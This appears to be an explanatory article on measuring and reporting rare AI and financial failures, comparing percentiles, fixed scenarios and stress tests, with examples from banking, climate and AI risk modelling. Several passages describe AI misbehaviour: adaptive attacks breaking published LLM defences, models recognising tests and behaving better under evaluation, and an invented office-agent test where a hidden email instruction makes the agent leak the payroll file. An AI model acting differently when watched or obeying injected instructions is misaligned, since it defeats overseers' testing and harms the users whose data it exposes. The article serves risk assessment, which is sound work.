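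Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which defences to improve first. Even these judgements need care, because the attack that looks worst can change if the simulated experts give narrower ranges.

The results also depend on the models' fixed assumptions that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and face no new defences. The "current" AI in the models predates Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack in AISI's test.

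### An uncertain average and a bad year

SaferAI's distributions describe uncertainty about the *average* annual harm. A 95th percentile of $1 billion would mean a 5% probability that the average is above $1 billion, not that losses exceed $1 billion in one year out of 20.

Suppose all the experts knew that an attack costing $1 billion would happen once a century on average. The average annual harm would then be known to be exactly $10 million, so every percentile of its distribution would also be $10 million. But the actual loss would be zero in about 99 years out of 100, and usually $1 billion in the remaining year.

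*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates the expected legal liability of an AI service at 10,000 a year, which it offers only as an order of magnitude. It multiplies about 3.2 million queries a year by the share that are relevant (1%), the rate at which the model fails on them (1%), the share of failures that lead to enforcement (0.1%) and damages of about 32,000 per case. These figures can also be used to work out the liability in a bad year from the average.

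These figures imply an average of 0.32 cases a year. If cases arise independently and all cost the same, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution:

| Cases in a year | Probability | Liability |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 73% | 0 |
| One | 23% | 32,000 |
| Two | 3.6% | 63,000 |
| Three or more | 0.4% | 95,000 or more |

The service would never face a liability of exactly 10,000. The 95th percentile is 32,000 and the 99th is 63,000. If the damages also varied from case to case, the upper percentiles could be much higher.

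SaferAI's program would need a similar extra step to report annual harm as a percentile. Each run would draw a set of uncertain averages, then simulate one year of attacks with a separate loss for each successful attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which they did not model separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss.

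*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says its method can state harm as a percentile, for example by giving the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a given amount. The nine models instead support claims about *expected* damage, such as the paper's example of 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

### Tenfold bands

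Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the nuclear accident studies, to AI. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's capabilities to possible harms, then assign each harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels instead of a precise probability. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

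A table converts each pair of harm and probability levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. It assigns level 6 to at least 40,000 deaths with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and also to at least 500 million deaths with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. At the lower ends of these bands, the expected number of deaths is 40 for the first and 5 for the second. The table therefore gives catastrophes more weight than multiplying probability by harm would, which is consistent with Kaplan and Garrick's objection to that formula.

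Bands are a sensible way to avoid a figure as precise as 0.37% for something that has never happened, but the range widens when an assessor multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which covers three bands. An assessor who takes the top of every band repeats the cautious analyst's mistake. The published scale also has no level for probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

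The method errs on the high side by design, keeping the highest estimate if team members still disagree after discussing their reasons. If five assessors' estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one band, the highest will be nearly 1.2 bands too high on average, or a factor of about 15. This makes sense when screening for risks, because missing a serious one may be far worse than investigating a false alarm. But the result is not a percentile of anything, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

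The summary also reports the highest risk level in each category. A system with one scenario at level 6 therefore gets the same score as a system with 30 such scenarios. Readers can tell the two systems apart by checking a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

### Do numbers make opinions look like measurements?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a common complaint about people who put a probability on an AI catastrophe: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." The complaint also largely applies to many of the inputs to SaferAI's models. The result looks like a measurement after a program has drawn thousands of values from fitted curves, but it still rests on the experts' opinions.

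Some of those opinions were doubtful. One expert gave a value three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about SaferAI's work, reports that some experts did not think the test task was relevant to the attack step they had to estimate. One reader suggested asking experts directly about the outcome of interest. Dividing a question into parts can compound a shared bias. If experts overestimate each of ten multiplied factors by 10%, the product is about 2.6 times too high.

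Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts may both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware when one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects attacks to succeed ten times as often. If they gave those numbers, a defender would see the difference and could look for evidence on the success rate. Murray and colleagues add in the methodology paper that a forecast of ten times more damage is much easier to disprove than a forecast of "significantly" more.

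This argument is strongest for frequent crimes such as ransomware, where a few years of losses could show that a forecast was badly wrong. It is weaker for bioterrorism, because decades without an attack would be compatible with very different estimates.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much the risk of bioterrorism would rise if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make dangerous viruses. GovAI, a research institute, based the model on historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. A chart in the report shows the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside the median of the reviewers' answers for each. Readers can see whether the reviewers were generally more worried than the author, but the medians don't show how much the reviewers disagreed with each other.

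The way an analyst combines expert opinions can change the result considerably. Suppose three experts' median estimates of a harm are 1, 10 and 100, and each expert has a lognormal distribution with a 95th percentile ten times the median. The 95th percentiles are then 10, 100 and 1,000, with a median of 100. If the analyst instead combines the three distributions with equal weight, as SaferAI's program does, the 95th percentile is about 440 and the probability of a harm above 100 is 18%.

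Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators compare the results of risk models with limits set in advance. With a limit of 200 on the 95th percentile, the system in this example would pass if the analyst used the median and fail if they combined the distributions. A regulator would therefore have to specify the method along with the limit. It would also need each expert's estimates, because neither 100 nor 440 shows that one expert is much more worried than the others.

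Asking more experts adds less information if they share the same sources and assumptions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave probabilities for different levels of harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.2, Kish's formula implies that the 272 would provide about as much information as five independent experts.

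## When do percentiles mislead, and when is a fixed scenario the better test?

A million simulated runs can all share the same mistake, because they all come from the probability distribution the analyst chose. A fixed scenario avoids this source of error because it doesn't require a distribution.

### A heavier tail behind the same accounts

So far, the computer service's monthly losses have followed a lognormal distribution. Suppose they really follow a *log-logistic* distribution, in which the probability of a loss above $x$ (in thousands of dollars) is

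$$P(X>x)=\frac{1}{1+(x/100)^{1.143}}.$$

This curve has the same median and the same 90th percentile as the lognormal one, but a heavier tail.

| Figure | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 75th percentile | 275 | 261 |
| 90th percentile | 684 | 684 |
| 95th percentile | 1,179 | 1,315 |
| 99th percentile | 3,277 | 5,571 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10,306 | 42,100 |
| Mean | 308 | 718 |

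Over three years, the company would average 1.8 months costing more than 1.179 million dollars under the lognormal curve and 2.0 under the log-logistic curve, so it could hardly tell from its accounts which curve it faced. Yet a month costing more than 10.3 million dollars would come about once in 83 years under the lognormal curve and once in 17 years under the log-logistic. A budget based on the lognormal mean would also be too low if the log-logistic curve were correct, because the log-logistic mean is more than twice as high.

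This objection is much stronger against the 99.9th percentile than against the 95th, where the curves differ by only 12%. The analyst can also fit both curves and report both results. A manager who learns that the 99.9th percentile could be 10 million or 42 million dollars knows not to base the company's insurance on either figure alone. The planner's "severe" scenario of 2,000 stays the same whichever curve is right, but that also means it can't reveal the difference between the curves.

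### Banks' value at risk in 2007 and 2008

In August 2007, a hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) quote the bank's chief financial officer, who blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". They calculate that if daily results follow a bell curve, a single loss of 25 standard deviations should occur about once in $10^{135}$ years.

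The curve was probably wrong. Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative, would produce such a day about once in 2,100 years with the same standard deviation. That is far more plausible, but it still doesn't explain several such days in a row. Markets had probably become much more volatile than the model assumed. Other funds lost money too. Khandani and Lo, who studied the episode, cite losses of 5% to 30% that month at some of the most consistently profitable funds that trade by mathematical rules.

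O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily 99% value at risk at five large US banks with the banks' trading results. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the banks' figures, which were on average about twice the true 99th percentile of loss. During the crisis, losses exceeded the figures significantly more than 1% of the time at every bank, often in clusters. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that losses at the Swiss bank UBS exceeded its value at risk on 16 days in one quarter, the first times this had happened since 1998. An accurate model would average less than one such day per quarter.

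Over the whole period, the rate at four of the five US banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who checked only the total would have approved figures that were too high for years and then too low in the crisis.

Three of the five banks used *historical simulation*, which applies past market movements to a bank's current holdings and takes a percentile of the results. The banks' records went back about three years on average, and in mid-2007 those years had been calm. Three years contain about 750 trading days, so the 99% figure is roughly the loss on the eighth-worst day, and it doesn't move far until several terrible days enter the record.

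A defender of percentiles can point out that a better model was available. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried GARCH, which raises its volatility forecast after large market movements. In the crisis, losses still exceeded its 99% figure too often, but they did so less often than they exceeded the banks' own figures, and the breaches didn't cluster. However, GARCH overreacted to single large losses. Switching from value at risk to expected shortfall would not have solved the problem, because their estimates of expected shortfall were also too low in the crisis.

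In the journal version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that the banks' figures were too cautious again after the crisis, as one would expect from historical simulation once its records are full of crisis days.

In 2006, a bank could have tested the effect of house prices falling by a third, however calm the previous three years had been. But somebody would have had to think of that scenario and persuade the bank to take it seriously without being able to say how likely it was.

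### Futures that nobody can count

The company can eventually learn which curve fits its losses by collecting data on more accounts. Nobody can learn the distribution of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions in 2100 this way, because that year will happen only once and its emissions depend on choices people have not yet made.

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emission scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers have to weigh how likely dangerous warming is, and that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, and a century of population growth, technology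 and politics cannot be repeated. They added that people may change course because of the forecast, and they feared that expert probabilities would conceal how little anyone knew.

Schneider was right that somebody would supply the probabilities. Also in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming between 1990 and 2100 of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. But weighting scenarios equally favours the families that contain more of them. Of the 40 scenarios, 17 belonged to a family with rapid economic growth and only six to a family describing a divided world with a fast-growing population, so these families received 42.5% and 15% of the total weight. Weighting the four families equally would have given each 25%. The probabilities therefore depend partly on how many variants the modelling teams happened to produce, which supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's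 argument.

The IPCC has since compromised by giving ranges within fixed scenarios. Its 2021 report gives a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C for warming by the end of the century under an intermediate emission scenario, and 3.3 to 5.7 °C under a very high one. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds, but the report assigns no probabilities to the scenarios themselves. The nuclear cooling rule treats its pipe break the same way.

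Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, designed a different approach called *robust decision making*. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. The analyst simulates a plan in thousands of possible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The planners then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They wait until the end to consider how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

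Suppose the computer company can run its service from one data centre or two. One centre costs $2 million a year if the local power supply stays reliable and $12 million if it deteriorates. Two centres cost $5 million either way. If $p$ is the probability that the supply deteriorates, one centre is cheaper on average when $2+10p<5$, which means $p$ is below 30%. Two engineers who put the probability at 5% and 20% disagree by a factor of four, but both should choose one centre. Their disagreement matters to the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 30%.

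Some analysts go further and ignore probabilities altogether. They compare plans by *regret*, the extra cost of a plan over the best plan for the future that occurs. The maximum regret is $7 million for one centre and $3 million for two, so an analyst who wants to minimize it would build two, even if everyone agreed that $p$ was only 1%. Ignoring probabilities can therefore make the choice depend on a far-fetched future.

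In *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) apply a related method to the euro-area economy. They sample many combinations of financial shocks, spread evenly over ranges set in advance, and use a statistical model to forecast growth and inflation for each. A search program then finds the ranges of shocks that most often lead to outcomes a central bank would want to prevent. It might find a combination, such as falling share prices together with rising bond yields, that people would not have thought of by considering each shock separately.

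The share of runs with a bad outcome depends on the range the analyst samples, so it is not a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one. If the analyst samples falls in share prices evenly between 0% and 40%, a quarter of the runs have a fall of more than 30%. If the range is widened to 80%, the share rises to 62.5%. Kwakkel and colleagues also found that larger models with a better fit to past data tended to produce a narrower spread of outcomes. An analyst who picks a model only for its fit may therefore underestimate extreme outcomes, as the banks did when they relied on calm years.

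### Attackers choose their inputs

Ordinary users may rarely see a model's worst weakness, but an attacker looks for it. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million makes a model reveal dangerous information every time. A tester who samples ordinary use would find a failure rate of one in a million, and every percentile of the per-prompt failure probability up to the 99.9999th could be zero. An attacker who finds that prompt succeeds on every attempt and can publish it for others to use.

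A probability measured before an attack may no longer apply once attackers respond to the defence. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported tests of 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each one, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The earlier figures may have been accurate for the attacks the defenders had tried, but they were not an upper limit on how often an adapted attack could succeed.

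Testers can partly answer this objection by sampling attackers instead of prompts. They could give each of 20 skilled people 40 hours to break a model's safeguards and count each person's attempt as one run. If all 20 failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 14% at 95% confidence. Testers can also report the time attackers need. AISI reported in 2025 that the time its experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

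These measurements are useful for comparing safeguards, but they depend on how closely the 20 people resemble real attackers in skill, patience and tools. They can also mislead when many people may try, because small individual chances add up, as they did for the slow servers.

A fixed scenario doesn't require an estimate of how often attackers succeed. Engineers assume that an attacker has already got past the model's refusals, just as nuclear engineers assume that a pipe has broken, and check what would still prevent harm. For an office agent, they could check whether it can reach the payroll files, whether a person has to approve a transfer, and how quickly someone would notice. If nothing else would prevent harm, the company has a problem however rarely the refusals fail.

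### Models that recognise a test, and uses that nobody tested

An AI model can also make a test unrepresentative by behaving differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test runs and never fails in those. If its failure probability in real use is $p$, the probability the tester measures is

$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,p.$$

After 3,000 clean runs, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the measured probability. If the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests, the limit for real use is 1%. If it recognised them all, the runs would be no evidence about real use, however many there were.

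In 2025, researchers found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In other experiments that year, some models misbehaved more often when researchers removed or suppressed signs that the model had recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 described the ability to tell tests from real use as increasingly common. None of these findings gives a reliable value of $r$ for a particular test. Testers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

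Fixed scenarios don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, and they may make the problem worse. An elaborate invented story, in which an agent happens to find both a secret and an opportunity to misuse it, may be easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary request. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real users' requests, with permission, and by checking a sample of the model's work after release.

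What people ask a model to do can also change after release. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 chat answers and once in 500 agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 1% of its use during testing, the overall failure rate is about one in 33,000. If their share later grows to 30%, the rate rises about twentyfold, to one in 1,650, even though the model hasn't changed. Use can shift quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed its Claude model a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

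A tester can report a separate failure rate for each known use, so readers can recalculate the total as the mix of uses changes. This isn't possible for a use that didn't exist at the time of the test. A fixed scenario can still cover that use if someone has imagined it, as with an agent controlling a factory.

### Starting from the failure

In *reverse stress testing*, the analyst starts with a failure and looks for conditions that would cause it. In 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked each of 110 banks to invent a geopolitical crisis that would cut its capital ratio by at least three percentage points (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its assets, weighted by their risk. The ECB chose three points because, over the past 15 to 20 years, European Union banking sectors that lost capital in a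 given year typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points.

The banks wrote about wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and broken supply chains. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, possibly including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The exercise revealed reasoning mistakes that a percentile would have hidden. Some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to their most vulnerable loans. Others assumed they could keep expanding in a severe downturn. The ECB also criticised plans to sell loans or raise new capital on ambitious terms while markets were in crisis. Many banks planned similar measures, which would work less well if they all tried them at once.

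The method's weakness is that it assigns no probability to the target. If a bank would lose three points only under shocks worse than almost anything in the historical record, it may be very safe, or its model may respond too little to shocks. The ECB acknowledges both explanations. It also told banks to choose the scenario most relevant to them, even if another was more likely, so the scenarios don't show which banks are in more danger.

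An AI developer could use the same method, starting with an outcome such as an agent deleting the only copy of a customer's records. For that to happen, the agent would need permission to delete them, and there would have to be no working backup and nobody checking the command. An engineer can verify each condition directly, and the permissions and backup are the same whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

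### Finding the likeliest route to a given loss

Many combinations of events can cause the same loss, and some are much more plausible than others. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, look for the most likely scenario among all those that cause at least a chosen loss $\ell$. If market movements follow a multivariate bell curve and the loss is $c^\top z$, the answer is

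$$z^*=\mu+\frac{\ell-c^\top\mu}{c^\top\Sigma c}\,\Sigma c.$$

Here $z$ lists the movements, $\mu$ their averages and $c$ the loss per unit of each movement. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the movements vary and how strongly they are correlated.

An invented portfolio loses $1 million for each 1% fall in share prices and $0.5 million for each 1% fall in bond prices. The price movements average zero, with standard deviations of 10% for shares and 4% for bonds and a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula, the most likely way to lose $31 million is a 27.5% fall in shares and a 7% fall in bonds. A planner who stressed only shares would need a 31% fall to produce the same loss, but that scenario is about 13 times less likely under the curve because shares and bonds usually fall together in this example. The chance of losing at least $31 million is about 0.27%.

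Real markets have heavier tails than a bell curve, so Glasserman and colleagues start from past cases with losses of at least $\ell$ and average the market movements in them. Heavy tails make that average more severe than the most likely movements, because it includes some losses far beyond $\ell$. To correct for this, they multiply it by $(\nu-1)/\nu$, where a smaller $\nu$ means a heavier tail. Typical market data has a $\nu$ between 5 and 7, which gives a factor of 0.80 to 0.86. An average fall of 35% would become a most likely fall of 28% to 30%.

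They warn that relying on one scenario, even the most likely one, can mislead, so they estimate a whole region of plausible severe scenarios. The procedure also needs past losses at least as large as the one in question. For a loss larger than any on record, the analyst has to extrapolate, and the choice of tail matters again.

### Thousands of scenarios with probabilities attached

In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) combine simulation and scenarios on a much larger scale. Their model covers 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks. They simulate many possible futures from the end of 2022 by drawing shocks from the historical record and varying the model's estimated coefficients. The table shows the capital ratio of the whole banking system, which started at 15.2%. Low percentiles are the bad outcomes.

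| Years ahead | Median | 5th percentile | 1st percentile | Probability of falling below 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13.2% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 11.8% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 9.5% | −3.2% | 9% |

In the worst tenth of the runs at one year, inflation jumps, interest rates rise sharply, and share and bond prices fall. In the worst tenth at three years, the usual cause is an ordinary recession with rising unemployment and bad loans. A supervisor who tested only a recession could therefore miss the more immediate danger of a jump in inflation and interest rates.

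The method can also assign a probability to a scenario. Aikman and colleagues split the worst tenth of outcomes at three years into two equal groups, one with looser monetary policy and high inflation and the other with tighter policy and lower inflation. Each group has a 5% probability. Berkowitz found that banks' stress tests lacked this kind of figure.

The model also shows why making a scenario somewhat harsher is a poor substitute for searching. A moderate slowdown hardly affects well-capitalised banks, but once banks are weak, a slightly deeper recession can cause a large further loss of capital, so a scenario just short of that point would give false reassurance.

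All these probabilities still depend on the model. When Aikman and colleagues drew shocks from fitted curves instead of directly from history, the bad outcomes became more extreme, although they say their main results did not change. The model also doesn't allow banks to raise new capital or reorganise, so the −3.2% should not be taken as a forecast. Aikman and colleagues consider the 0.2% scenarios too improbable to interpret quantitatively.

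Using thousands of scenarios would take banks a lot of computation, because they have to revalue every holding in each one. The Federal Reserve's annual test of market losses already specifies movements in around 20,000 prices and rates for a single scenario. *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proposes simulating thousands of such scenarios and estimating each bank's losses with a simpler calculation. The method keeps the scenarios in the worst 1% for any bank in any quarter, then uses a clustering program to group them and pick representatives. The banks would run only this small set in full. A scenario that hurts just one bank can still enter the pool, so the banks are less likely to all overlook the same risk than if they were all given one scenario. They could still do so if the historical record contains nothing like the next crisis.

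### Which test suits which decision

The choice depends mainly on whether the probabilities are good enough for the decision at hand.

| Situation | Better test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases recur often, and the percentile is moderate | Percentile | Later results can show that it is wrong |
| Losses have many separate causes | Percentile | Combining every bad assumption would exaggerate the total |
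| A person deliberately picks the worst input | Fixed scenario that assumes the attack succeeds | Ordinary use does not limit the attacker |
| Engineers have to design or repair a specific defence | Fixed scenario | They need to know the order of events |
| Experts' probabilities differ enough to change the decision | Many scenarios without probabilities | The planners can look for a plan that works in most of them |
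| One outcome would be ruinous, but its causes are unclear | Reverse stress test | The search begins with the outcome that matters |

One organisation may need several of these tests. The computer company can plan its cash reserves from the 90th and 95th percentiles, which hardly depend on the choice of curve. But the two curves' estimates for a ten-million-dollar month differ by a factor of about five, and the company can't tell from its accounts which is right, so it would do better to work out what could cost it that much.

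## What should a report on rare failures contain, and do readers understand it?

The computer company's analyst could calculate every percentile correctly and still mislead the manager, who might take the 99th percentile for the largest possible loss and so arrange too little insurance. Psychologists and economists have tested how people read ranges and percentiles, mostly in weather forecasts and official statistics. Their results are useful for wording a report on an AI model's rare failures.

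### How people read a range

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that tomorrow's high will be between 38 °F and 44 °F, and draws this range as a bracket with a number at each end. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) report that about a third of the people they tested took the upper number for the daytime high and the lower one for the night-time low, even though a key explained the bracket. Joslyn and Savelli call this the *deterministic construal error*, which means mistaking a picture of uncertainty for a definite forecast. People who read the interval as text rarely made this error. Most experiments can't detect it because the experimenters tell participants at the start that the picture shows uncertainty.

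Written intervals need care too. Joslyn and Savelli explain in *A corrigendum on Visualizing uncertainty for non-expert end users* that one of their figures originally gave an 80% chance that the high would be at least 44 °F and at most 38 °F, which is impossible.

Readers who understand an interval benefit from it. In the three experiments of *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, participants estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Those given intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, were more decisive, and expected a narrower range of outcomes than those given a single number. People apparently don't expect a single-number forecast to come true exactly, so they imagine their own range, which may be too wide.

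A range alone doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (2015) found that people imagine very different distributions behind the same range. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave participants rainfall intervals for invented towns and asked how likely various totals were. Participants more often imagined a distribution that was too wide or too flat when the interval had a high probability, such as 95%. Readers may also mistake a marked 90th percentile for the maximum, even if the key explains it. Giving several percentiles, each with the share of cases beyond it, leaves readers less to guess about the distribution.

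### Does stated uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust its results less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. The researchers took short news texts, some on contested topics such as immigration, and added either a numerical range or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range reduced trust only slightly, and the verbal statement reduced it more. Participants' earlier beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

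*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

A small average effect can hide opposite reactions among readers. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in earlier studies of environmental risk took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These studies also concerned statistics and public health. Readers could react much more strongly to a developer that admits its agent might cause 1,000 catastrophes in a million uses.

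Central banks have a similar problem with inflation forecasts. Many publish *fan charts*, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands that each cover a stated share of outcomes. *Anchors aweigh?*, a study published by the Bank of England, compared fan charts with single forecasts, ranges, box plots, dot plots and speedometers. Fan charts were best overall at showing both experts and UK households the expected value and the uncertainty together.

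In a second experiment, 1,600 people gave their own inflation forecasts, saw the bank's forecast and then saw how wrong it had been. *Anchors aweigh?* reports that a single forecast initially kept people's expectations slightly closer to the bank's. After a forecast error, expectations drifted away, especially if inflation had moved further from the target, but they drifted less among people who had seen a fan chart.

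Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, reached a less favourable result. In their laboratory economy, where participants' expectations influenced inflation, single forecasts managed those expectations better than forecasts that showed uncertainty, and reduced disagreement. This is a drawback of showing uncertainty for a central bank that wants everyone to expect 2% inflation, but it matters much less to a safety tester, who wants readers to expect surprises.

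### Percentiles under the name of scenarios

Firms that sell packaged investments (PRIIPs) to the public in the European Union must give buyers a short information document. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) requires the document to show a stress, an unfavourable, a moderate and a favourable scenario. In the original method, the last three were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of estimated returns, usually based on the previous five years of prices. They were called scenarios but didn't describe what would cause each outcome, and buyers couldn't tell from the names how likely each outcome was.

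The documents came into use in 2018, after several good years for shares, and some "unfavourable" scenarios showed a profit. That January, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that some scenarios might be too optimistic and could mislead buyers.

For example, suppose a fund's value grew over the past five years by an average of 10% a year on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 8%. If returns follow a bell curve on that scale, the 10th percentile after another five years is a *gain* of 31%. But if the long-run average is really 4% and the standard deviation 15%, the true 10th percentile is a loss of about 21%, and 58% of outcomes are worse than the 31% gain published as "unfavourable".

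The EU's financial supervisors, the ESAs (2020), ran consumer tests of new ways to present the documents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (2021) then changed the calculation and the presentation. For most funds, the three scenarios now come from the worst, median and best results over at least ten years, while many structured products still use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. "Unfavourable" can therefore mean the worst result from that period in one document and a one-in-ten result in another. The wording "one outcome in ten is worse than this" would avoid the confusion.

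### A model report for an office agent

Suppose a developer plans to release an agent that answers email, edits files and issues refunds for small businesses. The developer has tested the agent in copies of the businesses' systems. A report on 3,000 runs might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | A random sample of the 2 million requests that trial customers made in September. Hospitals and banks took no part in the trial. |
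| Unit of a run | One request, from the first message until the agent stops, including every action |
| Severity scale | Dollar cost of repairing the harm. "Catastrophic" means more than $1 million, or permanent loss of a customer's records. |
| Runs and dependence | 3,000 requests, one attempt each, with no memory or files shared between runs |
| Percentiles, fixed before the test | 1 run in 20 costs more than $40 (95% interval $33 to $48). 1 in 100 costs more than $600 ($420 to $950). |
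| Expected shortfall | The worst 1% of runs cost $2,100 on average, with a standard error of about $650. |
| Catastrophic outcomes | None in 3,000 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1,000 in a million. |
| Judge error | The judge, an AI model, caught all 50 catastrophes that testers had planted in other records. |
| Worst run | The payment service returned an error after each refund, so the agent refunded the same $120 order 150 times. Total cost: $18,000. |
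| Named scenarios | A hidden instruction in an email asks for the payroll file. The agent sent it in 4 of 100 attempts. |

A hospital can see from the entry on inputs that the results may not apply to it. The unit matters because a rate per action would look much lower than a rate per request. The entry on dependence matters because repeated attempts at one request would not count as separate runs.

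The developer fixes the percentiles in advance so that it can't choose the most flattering ones. If it chose them after seeing these results, it could publish the $40 figure and leave out the $600 one.

The worst 1% consists of 30 runs that cost $63,000 in total, and the repeated refund accounts for 29% of that. The other 29 runs average $1,550. A reader who sees only the expected shortfall can't tell that one fault had such a large effect. The description also gives an engineer something to fix, such as a limit of one refund per order.

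A judge that misses catastrophes makes the agent look safer than it is. If the judge catches a share $c$ of catastrophes, the upper limit on their true rate is the upper limit on the rate of detected catastrophes divided by $c$. A judge that catches half of them would raise a limit of 0.100% to 0.2%. Catching 50 out of 50 shows with 95% confidence that $c$ is at least 94%, which raises the limit to 0.106%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong.

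Planted catastrophes may be easier to recognise than real ones, so people should also reread some of the runs that the judge passed. Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than this human check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, points out that judges from the same family of models may agree because they share assumptions.

The developer should keep the payroll test out of the percentiles. Testers chose it because it was dangerous, so adding 100 attempts from it to the 3,000 ordinary requests would produce a rate that describes neither group. The test is meant to show what happens once an attacker has found a way in.

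### What 3,000 runs can support

By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 runs without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, about 1,000 of the agent's next million requests would end in catastrophe. If the rate were one in 10,000, or 100 catastrophes per million requests, the developer would have a 74% chance of seeing none in the test.

The same limits apply to the percentiles of cost.

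| Percentile of cost | Runs expected beyond it | What the developer can report |
|---|---:|---|
| 95th | 150 | An estimate with a fairly narrow interval, between the 2,826th and 2,874th costs in ascending order |
| 99th | 30 | An estimate with a wider interval, between the 2,959th and 2,981st costs |
| 99.9th | 3 | An upper limit at 95% confidence, equal to the largest cost, $18,000 |
| 99.99th | 0.3 | Nothing without an assumed curve |

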